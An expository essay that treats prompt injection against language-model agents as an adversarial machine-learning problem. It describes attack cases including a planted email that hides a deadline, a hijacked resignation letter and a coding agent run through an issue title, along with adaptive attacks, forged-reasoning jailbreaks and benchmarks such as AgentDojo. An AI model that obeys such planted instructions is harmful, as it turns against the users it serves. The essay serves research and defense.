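# Prompt injection as an adversarial robustness problem

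## What adversarial examples and prompt injections are

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model. An attacker writes instructions into an email, a web page or a file. The software passes this text to the model to read, and the model acts on the instructions as though its user had given them. The harm depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only writes text can do little beyond misleading its user, while an agent (a language model that can operate tools) can send mail, pay bills or run programs.

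In 2013, machine-learning researchers described a similar weakness in neural networks that label photographs. They named the inputs that exploit it adversarial examples. For more than ten years, researchers have proposed defenses and broken many of them. Some of those who broke the defenses now study prompt injection and regard it as the same problem.

### A panda and a gibbon

An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and outputs a label with a degree of confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a panda picture by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, which is too small for a person to see. The network, GoogLeNet, labeled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labeled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according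 to *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

Nobody would hit on such a change by luck. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated it, with a formula they named the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. J is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased. The formula keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and multiplies it by a small number ε. The attacker adds the result, η, to the image, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss.

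An adversarial example is an input that someone alters on purpose so that a neural network gives a wrong output. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which framed the task as a search. Given an image x and a wrong label l, the goal is to find the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, but an approximate search succeeded on every image they tried. In one set of unrelated pictures, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich".

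They compared these changes with random noise. When heavy noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, computed against that particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Accuracy on ordinary or even badly damaged pictures is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when an opponent chooses the picture.

Many of these images also fooled networks other than the one Szegedy and colleagues had computed them for, an effect researchers call transfer. Between 2% and 87% of the altered digits transferred, depending on the pair of networks.

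### An email to an assistant

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's inbox, and the user asks for a summary of the new mail with anything urgent at the top. One message concerns a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing, but it comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant follows the instruction and writes a normal summary of the rest. The user sees only the summary and misses the deadline.

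*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to attack 13 leading models, which used a scenario of this kind. The attacker needs only the user's address, not a password or access to the user's machine. Other scenarios change the attacker's goal or the channel that carries the injection. CyberScoop describes an OpenAI demonstration in which the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a real incident on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker opened an issue with a specially written title, and a coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

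A jailbreak is a prompt that a user, acting as the attacker, uses to get a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a third party who may never have interacted with the model, and the user is the victim.

People confuse prompt injection and jailbreaking often enough that the software developer Simon Willison wrote a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). Some papers add to the confusion by calling an attack "direct" prompt injection when the user is the attacker. They call the email case "indirect" prompt injection, while US government evaluators prefer the term "agent hijacking".

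### What the agent reads, and who wrote it

A language model has a single input, a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) that the software around the model assembles. The sequence starts with the system prompt, where the developer sets out the agent's job, its limits and the tools it may call. The user's request follows. The model responds with a tool call, in this case a request to list the inbox. The software runs the call and appends the result to the sequence. The model then reads the whole sequence again, including the emails, before generating its next output.

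Each piece carries a tag for its role, such as system, user or tool. According to Chen and colleagues, a library function joins the tagged messages into one string, and a well-written library prevents text in one message from escaping it and passing for another role. An attacker therefore cannot forge the real tags but can type text that resembles them. Even the real tags are only labels in the input, and whether the model acts on them depends on its training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, traces the weakness to this mixing of instructions and data in one input. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, its staff call injection the latest form of a very old problem in computer security.

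In the email case, the attacker controls only the body of one message in one tool's output, and can't change the system prompt, the user's request or the other emails. Trusted input is text whose instructions the model should follow, and untrusted input is text it should use only as information. Chen and colleagues define the problem so that the agent always knows which is which. They exclude cases where the agent would have to infer the trust label, and cases where it should follow an instruction in the data because the instruction serves the user's request. This simplifies experiments, but the distinction is less clear in office use. For example, a user who tells the assistant to "do what Anna asks in her last email" makes that email trusted input.

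Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box attackers can read the model's weights and compute gradients, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with GoogLeNet. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who receive the model's numerical scores for possible outputs from those who receive only the finished text. Someone attacking a commercial assistant usually gets only the text, but they can test attacks from their own account first.

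Researchers tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot. Dziemian and colleagues showed competitors the whole conversation up to the injection point and the exact action to bring about, so they describe their results as an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents within a single turn. This seems fair for the attacker's knowledge but less convincing for effort, since competitors with more time or better search tools might have found more attacks.

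### AgentDojo

Much of the research on prompt injection uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test bed that simulates four settings in which an agent might work: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a bank; and a travel agency. It has 97 user tasks and a smaller set of injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. For example, a banking user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to their own account. In the travel setting, a user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, and the attacker wants the most expensive one in Paris.

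AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The first version had 629 such pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949, which *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down as 560 for the workspace, 144 for the bank, 140 for travel and 105 for Slack. All of the added pairs are in the workspace, where the number of injection tasks rose from 6 to 14. Some of the new tasks, which involve stealing large amounts of data, came from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the US government's copy of the software. The workspace now accounts for 59% of the pairs, up from 38%, so an average over version 1.2.1 mostly reflects results for office assistants and is not directly comparable with an average from 2024.

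In each trial, the software fills the setting with invented emails, files or transactions, some of which contain placeholders that the attack under test fills with text. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the experimenters can put the injection where the agent will look. The agent then works on the user's request. When it stops, one piece of code checks whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for instance whether the money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code for both checks because the same injection might fool a language model acting as judge.

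They report three figures: how many user tasks the agent solves with no attack present, how many it still solves under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The last is hard to interpret alone, because an agent too weak to make a bank transfer will also fail to make the attacker's transfer. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models were easier to attack. As a control, AgentDojo can give the agent the injection task as an ordinary user request, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes as a baseline for what the agent can achieve.

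### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

A static benchmark tests every defense with the same list of attack prompts. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich, which developed AgentDojo together, deliberately built no fixed injections into it. Invariant Labs attributes that choice to the years of attack and counter-attack over adversarial examples. The software does ship with ready-made attack templates, though, and it is easy to run only one of them. The AgentDojo figures in *SecOPD* come from a single such template.

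CAISI measured how much the choice of attack matters. In AgentDojo's workspace, the strongest existing attack succeeded against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) in 11% of cases. CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the user tasks and tested them on the rest, so that they could not tailor the attacks to the test. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is old now, but it was the same in both measurements, and only the attacker had changed.

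### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR), when counted per attempt, is the share of attack attempts that succeed. ASR@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The two rates can differ widely. In the invented figures below, two agents each face ten tasks with five attempts per task, and each cell gives the number of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ASR per attempt | ASR@5 |
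|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10/50 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10/50 = 20% | 8/10 = 80% |

Agent A has almost no defense on two tasks but is sound on the rest. Agent B resists nearly every attempt, but an attacker who keeps trying succeeds on eight tasks out of ten. If attempts on task i succeed independently with probability pᵢ, the expected ASR@k is the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, which rises quickly with k. If 1% of attempts on a task succeed, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Adaptive attackers can do better because they learn from each failure.

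When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times on five injection tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would have succeeded in practically every case, so in some cases the attack must have failed almost every time. The agent in that experiment therefore behaved somewhat like A as well as like B.

Published figures use both counts, and variants of them. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt, depending on the model, though at least one attack succeeded against every model. Chen and colleagues report an ASR@800 on AgentDojo of 8.8% for their own defense and 78.8% for an earlier one. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tries seven templates on each of 130 task pairs and counts a pair as broken if any template works, which amounts to an ASR@7 with seven different texts.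 Because these measures differ, comparing 0.5% with 78.8% does not show which model is safer.

Which count matters more depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. Eight hundred strange emails to one inbox might attract attention. But an attacker who can test emails on a private copy of the same assistant may need to send only the one that worked.

### The same problem, the same outlook?

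Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses and broke most of them with success rates above 90%. They write that jailbreaks and injections are "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that the field has studied for a decade. Their team includes people who had earlier broken many image defenses. If they are right, the history of image classifiers suggests poor prospects for defenses against prompt injection. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors reported that every strategy they had tested failed because it was not adaptive. Each blocked one kind of attack but left another open to anyone who knew about the defense.

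OpenAI's more recent pessimism is much milder than the outlook from image classifiers, where an attacker with a short program could usually undo a defense completely. In December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*) and compared it to scams and social engineering. Banks and mail providers have never abolished fraud, but they keep it to a level that most customers can live with.

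Nasr and colleagues note a difference between attacks on image defenses and attacks on language models. Against image defenses, algorithms that needed little compute did far better than any human could. Against language models, the algorithms are slow and unreliable, and skilled people routinely beat them. A forecast for prompt injection therefore has to rest on how hard the attacker has to work as much as on the definition the two problems share.

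## What the attacker is allowed to change

The same formula describes both adversarial images and prompt injection. They differ mainly in one term, the perturbation set, which contains every change the attacker may make. Image researchers usually chose a set that a computer could search quickly and score without human help, but no such set exists for prompt injection.

### One formula for both problems

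Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest between attacker and defender as an optimization problem:

minimize over θ: E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The defender chooses θ, the network's weights. The attacker takes an ordinary input x, whose correct label is y, and adds a change δ from the perturbation set S. L is the loss (written J in the fast gradient sign method), and the inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one input. E averages this maximum over pairs (x, y) drawn from the inputs the network will receive in use. The defender wants weights that keep this average low, and researchers can train a network directly on this objective.

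The defender chooses θ first, and the attacker then picks δ knowing θ. A static benchmark reverses this order, so the defender sees the attacks first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this gives the defender a large advantage, because the defender can add samples of the attacks to the training data.

If the loss is close to zero, no change in S fools the network on the inputs it covers, but changes outside S may still fool it. Because the loss is an average, it can also be low when the model is weak on a few inputs, and an attacker who can choose which user to target will pick those inputs.

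For images, S is usually a norm ball, the set of all changes whose size is at most ε under a fixed measure. Mądry and colleagues measured size by the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε set to 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may change every value in the picture by up to 8.

For prompt injection, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LocalAlign*, split the input into a trusted command c and untrusted data d. The attacker can write in d but cannot touch c. In the same form as before, the problem becomes:

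minimize over θ: E [ max over s ∈ S of L(θ, (c, d ⊕ s), y) ]

Here s is the planted text, ⊕ means inserting it into the data, and y is the response the trusted command calls for. S is now the set of all texts that fit in the slots the attacker controls. For the assistant that summarizes an inbox, the slot is the body of one email, and the only firm limit is the maximum email length the software accepts.

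### Counting the possible attacks

An attacker who alters an image can have far more options than one who writes an email, so the number of possible texts alone doesn't explain why prompt injection is difficult. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 brightness values. If the attacker can move each value up to 8 levels either way, it has 17 possible settings (fewer close to black or full brightness). That allows about 17^3072 images, or 10^3780. Suppose an email attacker has 200 free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. That allows 100,000^200 strings, or 10^1000. The email attacker would need 756 tokens, roughly a page of text, to have as many options as the image attacker.

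A long web page has more possible texts than there are images in the perturbation ball. But both sets are too large to search one by one, so the difference in size doesn't matter. The attacker needs a search method that finds bad inputs directly, and such a method exists for images inside the ball.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step like the one in the fast gradient sign method, moves any pixel value outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit, and repeats. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The loss leveled off after a few steps, and the runs ended with similar losses but very different images. An attacker who has found one of these images therefore has little to gain from searching further. Mądry and colleagues could not rule out an isolated image with a much higher loss that gradients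 do not lead to, but their restarts never found one.

Text has no small steps of this kind. When a pixel value goes from 120 to 121, the gradient predicts the effect on the loss fairly well. The smallest change to a token is to replace it with a different one, and the gradient predicts the effect of so large a change poorly. A search program therefore has to try many replacements at each step and keep the best. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, a widely used program of this type, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune just 20 tokens.

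A defender who wants to train against such attacks needs far more compute. Gong and colleagues needed about 5 GPU-hours for ordinary fine-tuning (2.5 hours on two GPUs). They estimated that running a GCG-style search for every training example would take 31,928 GPU-hours, over 6,000 times as much, so they looked for an approximation that required less compute.

### What disappears without the ball

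The correct label also stays the same throughout the ball. If a change of 8 brightness levels cannot turn a cat into a dog, every image in the ball around a cat photograph still shows a cat. One human label then covers all 10^3780 images, so a program can score any attack that uses them. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation and note that images outside such balls are hard to evaluate automatically.

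A ball also has a radius, which lets researchers compare defenses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes two common measures, the worst loss within a given radius and the average size of the smallest change that fools the network. A radius is hard to define for an injection. Counting tokens doesn't work, because one short sentence can redirect an agent while a long newsletter is harmless.

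Gong and colleagues instead measure the distance between the answer the attacker wants and the correct one, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). In 6,133 examples tested on a model with an earlier defense, the model was more likely to produce the attacker's answer when it was closer to the correct one. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.22, so distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in log likelihood. This measure may help in choosing training examples, but it can't replace a radius.

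Without a perturbation ball to limit the attacker's edits, the correct answer can also change. To adapt an example from Gong and colleagues, suppose a user asks a shopping assistant to recommend the most suitable of three products, using descriptions written by the sellers. The correct answer is Product 1. The seller of Product 3 then edits his description, either to truthfully report a better battery, to falsely claim one, or to insert an instruction to recommend Product 3. All three edits change only the untrusted data, and the assistant may answer "Product 3" after any of them. That answer may well be correct after the truthful edit. After the false claim, the assistant has believed a lie, as a human shopper might, but only the inserted instruction is a prompt injection.

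A model that ignored every change in the data would resist all three edits but would be useless for shopping. Gong and colleagues therefore train only on examples in which the wrong answer responds directly to a planted command.

A simple automatic test also can't determine whether the attack in the shopping case succeeded. AgentDojo's code can check for a payment to the attacker because the user never asked for one, but the seller wants the kind of answer the user requested. The answer "Product 3" could be the result of an attack, a correct choice or an ordinary mistake. To distinguish these, the tester has to know the right answer beforehand and run the assistant again without the planted instruction. Even that is not enough for the inbox summary that leaves out a contract deadline, because many different summaries would be acceptable. A person or another model has to judge whether this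 one is.

Nasr and colleagues produced an injection of this sort against Data Sentinel, a defense that tests whether text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. The user's task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. The planted text redefined the task as spam detection and kept the positive-or-negative judgment as a clue to whether the text was spam. The injection got past the detector and switched the model to the attacker's task. Nasr and colleagues say such redefinitions could be very hard to detect, since the form of the output stays the same.

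### Did real attackers need invisible changes?

Long before chatbots were common, some image researchers doubted that the norm ball matched what real attackers can do. Gilmer and colleagues sorted what real attackers are free to submit into five groups.

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that no person can notice | None found |
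| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A voicemail or advertisement with hidden commands for a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

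Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for example, can crop the picture because viewers don't mind. Yet well over fifty papers on defenses assumed something close to indistinguishable changes, with an attacker who is given a random picture and may alter it only slightly. The most common example in these papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model.

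They also had technical objections. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it usually counts as a large change in any norm. In the simplest attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. Many defenses made this attack easier because they slightly raised the error rate on ordinary pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. Nobody had yet broken it within its norm ball, but it had learned to resist little beyond the changes in its perturbation set. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, the defense failed completely. They also tried drawing a line at a random angle across the picture. This attack required no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

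Prompt injection does not fit the first two groups, because the attacker usually writes the text from scratch and relies on its meaning, which a person reading it would also understand. The text has to contain the attacker's instructions, and if it is in an email the user might open, it should also avoid looking suspicious. Attacks on voice assistants are similar, since a device treats a stranger's recording as an order from its owner. The complaint that researchers were defending against an imaginary attacker is therefore much weaker for prompt injection.

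Ian Goodfellow, who had helped introduce norm-bounded attacks, was one of Gilmer's co-authors but disagreed with part of the argument. In a separate passage, he wrote that the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The fast gradient sign method picks out a tiny share of all possible images, but it finds an error in most undefended networks. This seems right for agents too. An assistant could handle thousands of ordinary emails without a mistake and still be unsafe if an attacker can reliably write an email that hijacks it.

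### A contest with human judges

Later in 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues) proposed a contest that did not limit attacks to a norm ball. Defenders would submit a model that labels pictures as "bird" or "bicycle", and attackers could send it any picture they liked. To win, an attacker needed a picture that every human judge recognized as one of the two and that the model confidently labeled as the other. A defense had to survive for 90 days to win the main prize.

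Without the ball to limit changes to a picture, people had to look at each one to establish the correct answer, so the organizers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day. They also threw out ambiguous pictures, such as one that might show either object, but an office assistant can't throw out ambiguous emails.

Brown and colleagues allowed the model to abstain. To stop defenders from submitting a model that always abstained, they required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of normal pictures. An agent can similarly ask the user before it acts. Brown and colleagues mention a home assistant that could ask for confirmation when it is unsure who should receive a message. But users will tolerate only so many questions, and an assistant that asks about every email saves them little time.

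### The case for a toy problem

Carlini and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the norm ball is "highly limited" and does not match real threats perfectly. They defended it by arguing that a network which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, who usually has more freedom. They added that a precise perturbation set makes a defense's claim testable, because an attack within the stated limits would refute it. Mathematicians can also prove theorems about a bounded set.

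Goodfellow was a co-author of Gilmer's, Brown's and Carlini's papers, and Carlini was a co-author of Brown's, so this was not a dispute between two camps. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the small-norm attack as a toy problem from the start, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions were networks trained directly on the toy problem, and these did not seem to carry over. A network's success against small-norm attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will resist other attacks, though its failure is still informative.

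Researchers could also set up a toy problem for prompt injection, for instance by allowing the attacker only 20 tokens at the end of an email. A model that fails under this limit also fails when the attacker can write the whole email, so the argument from failure still holds. Success would mean even less than it does for images. If PGD finds nothing in the ball, that is decent evidence that there is little to find, at least for attacks that use gradients, but GCG might find no 20-token attack either because the model is robust or because the search was too weak.

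### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the move to language models has made things worse for a field that was already struggling. Robustness within the norm ball was a narrow problem with clear rules, yet it remains largely unsolved after a decade. The new problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress.

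Prompt injection is one of their case studies. The attacker can use almost any text, hide an instruction in harmless material, and spread an attack over several turns, so they consider a standard toy problem inherently difficult to design. Attacks are also hard to optimize, both because text can't be changed in small steps and because an agent may call several tools in a row, and researchers often can't see the intermediate outputs that would show how close an attack came. Most attacks are therefore written by hand, and defenders train their models mainly on attacks they already know.

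Evaluation requires a realistic simulated workplace, which takes a lot of work to build and extend. Many researchers use something simpler and let a language model judge the results. Rando and colleagues point out that such judges are less accurate than people and that an attack may fool the judge along with the agent. They add that a defense containing a filter similar to the judge will get an inflated score. Nasr and colleagues had similar worries and checked all their successful attacks by hand. Companies also update commercial systems without notice, so a result from one month may be impossible to reproduce the next.

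The case for "harder to solve" and "harder to evaluate" is strong. "Harder to define" applies better to jailbreaks, where success depends on whether an output is harmful, which even people disagree about. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and that a tester can directly measure whether, say, the agent sent an unauthorized email. Success is harder to define when the attacker wants something close to what the user wants, as in the shopping case. How serious this problem is depends on whether attackers want to steal money or data, which leaves a clear trace, or to slant recommendations, which may leave none.

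In another respect, jailbreaks may be easier to defend against than prompt injection. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that a defender against jailbreaks only has to block certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, whatever the context. They doubt that this helps much, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. An image classifier can't block outputs this way, since it must answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat. A defender against prompt injection can hardly do so either. A bank transfer is the right action when the user asked for it and the wrong one when the request came from a planted email, so the defender usually can't just forbid it.

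Rando and colleagues advise researchers to state whether they aim to expose a danger in a real product or to advance scientific understanding. For the first aim, a convincing attack is enough, even on a loosely defined problem. For the second, they should pick a small, formal problem on which they can measure progress. Nasr and colleagues think evaluating language-model defenses has more in common with computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for each target, than with research on adversarial images. The formula used for images also applies to text, but no program yet computes its inner maximum for text as reliably as PGD approximates it for images.

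## Why the model errs in each case

The same formula describes what the attacker searches for in both image attacks and prompt injection, but it doesn't explain why the model fails. The causes seem to differ. A classifier that labels a panda "gibbon" has misread the picture, whereas an assistant that obeys a planted email has read the email correctly but followed an instruction that didn't come from its user. If the causes do differ, the many broken defenses against image attacks are weaker evidence about prompt injection than the shared formula suggests.

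### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations of adversarial images blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the image, w the weights and η the attacker's change, the output becomes:

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative one. The output then grows by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. Because ε limits each value separately, the attacker can add up more changes in a larger image.

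A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and an attacker changes each value by 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 0.031. If all the changes push the output the same way, it moves by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by only 0.017. In an image seven times as wide and as tall, the coordinated shift is 49 times larger, but the random one is only seven times larger. This is why a network can cope with heavy noise and still fail on a much smaller change that someone has computed for it.

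A model can have this weakness without hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, essentially one linear unit, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Deep networks are not linear overall, but their designers favor nearly linear components because these are easier to train. The fast gradient sign method, which computes changes to the input by treating the loss as linear, made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits. Training on digits altered this way lowered the error rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as expected, since random noise almost never lines up with the weights.

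### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked what the weights respond to in the first place. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

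E [ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change in the perturbation set S:

E [ min over δ ∈ S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A feature can help predict the label and still be brittle. Ordinary training rewards only correct prediction, so a network will use a brittle feature whenever it helps, even if no person would notice the feature.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would put it in a different class, then relabeled it with that class. To a person, the whole collection now looked mislabeled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. When they had picked the wrong classes at random,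 the new network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original collection and 10% for guessing.

In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A network that learned visible shapes from these images would call normal dogs cats and do badly on the test. The network trained on them still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, so the tiny changes must have contained information that also helps to classify normal photographs. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar pictures would pick up the same brittle features. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabeled images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

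People may be able to see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that human subjects guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image at well above chance on most of the images tested. Brittle features are also probably not the only cause of the errors. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything useful.

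Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers still have no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. They suggest that these errors arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons, which makes the features overlap. The overlap does little harm when few features are active, but an attacker can activate many features slightly, and their overlap with a target feature adds up to a false signal for it. This is similar to Goodfellow's account of small pixel changes adding up, with features inside the network in place of pixels. On this view, the relabeled images were informative because the attack had activated mixtures of useful features.

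Among toy models that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more overlap between features were more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could measure overlap only indirectly and could not change it, so they could not show that it causes the network's errors.

### Who is speaking?

A fluent injection doesn't need to contain a pattern that people can't perceive. The assistant that left the contract deadline out of its summary had interpreted the planted email correctly. It might have attributed the attacker's words to the user, or identified their source correctly and followed them anyway, and its output would look the same in either case.

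Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, therefore examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. They used probes, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role (system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool) from those activations. In real conversations, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe could learn to detect either the tag or the style. Ye and colleagues therefore wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag in turn. Because the wording stayed the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

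They then tested the probes on text whose style did not match its tags. In one conversation about gardening, passages in the style of a model's private reasoning averaged 85% on the probe's "reasoning" score with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% inside user tags. In 200 real conversations on each of four models, they put users' messages inside tool tags, where an agent would normally find a web page or an email. The "user" score stayed between 76% and 88%, depending on the model. It would have dropped to about zero if the tags had determined it.

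This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues planted a command to send a secret file to a remote server in web pages that an agent had to summarize. They wrapped the command in 212 templates, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest "user" scores and 70% in the group with the highest. This correlation doesn't settle the cause, because a template that raises the score might also be more persuasive for other reasons. But the correlation also held among templates that all claimed to quote the user, so the presence of that claim can't fully explain it.

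Ye and colleagues' experiments with forged reasoning are stronger evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they are trained to act on its conclusions. As a jailbreak, Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning to harmful requests, with arguments for complying. It succeeded in about 60% of attempts. Absurd arguments, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model rewrote the same arguments in ordinary prose, success fell from 61% to 10%. If the models had weighed the arguments, plausibility would have affected the success rate more than prose style did.

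Forged reasoning planted in web pages also made agents hand over the secret file in 56% to 70% of attempts, depending on the model. The plain command worked in at most 2% of attempts, except on one model, where it worked in 26%.

Ye and colleagues probed four models, all of moderate size, and left larger ones to future work. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) later tested how well a score for how much the untrusted text resembles a system message separates attacks from harmless text built from the same templates. On two models, the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The test was exploratory and used a different score, so its results can't be compared directly with those of Ye and colleagues.

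### Traces of a new task

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for a simpler trace, the difference between a model's activations before and after it read an outside document. They trained a linear classifier to detect from this difference whether the document contained a planted task. Its AUC was at least 0.99 on each of six models. The training data contained only ordinary planted tasks, such as trivia questions, but the classifier also recognized jailbreaks and malicious requests.

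It could even distinguish a direct request from the same question mentioned in passing, with an AUC of about 0.99 in the network's later layers but only about 0.6 in the early ones. A related measure of how far the activations had moved was about the same whether or not the model carried out the planted task. The model apparently detects the request in the document even when it doesn't comply. This fits the idea that fluent injections work because the model interprets them correctly.

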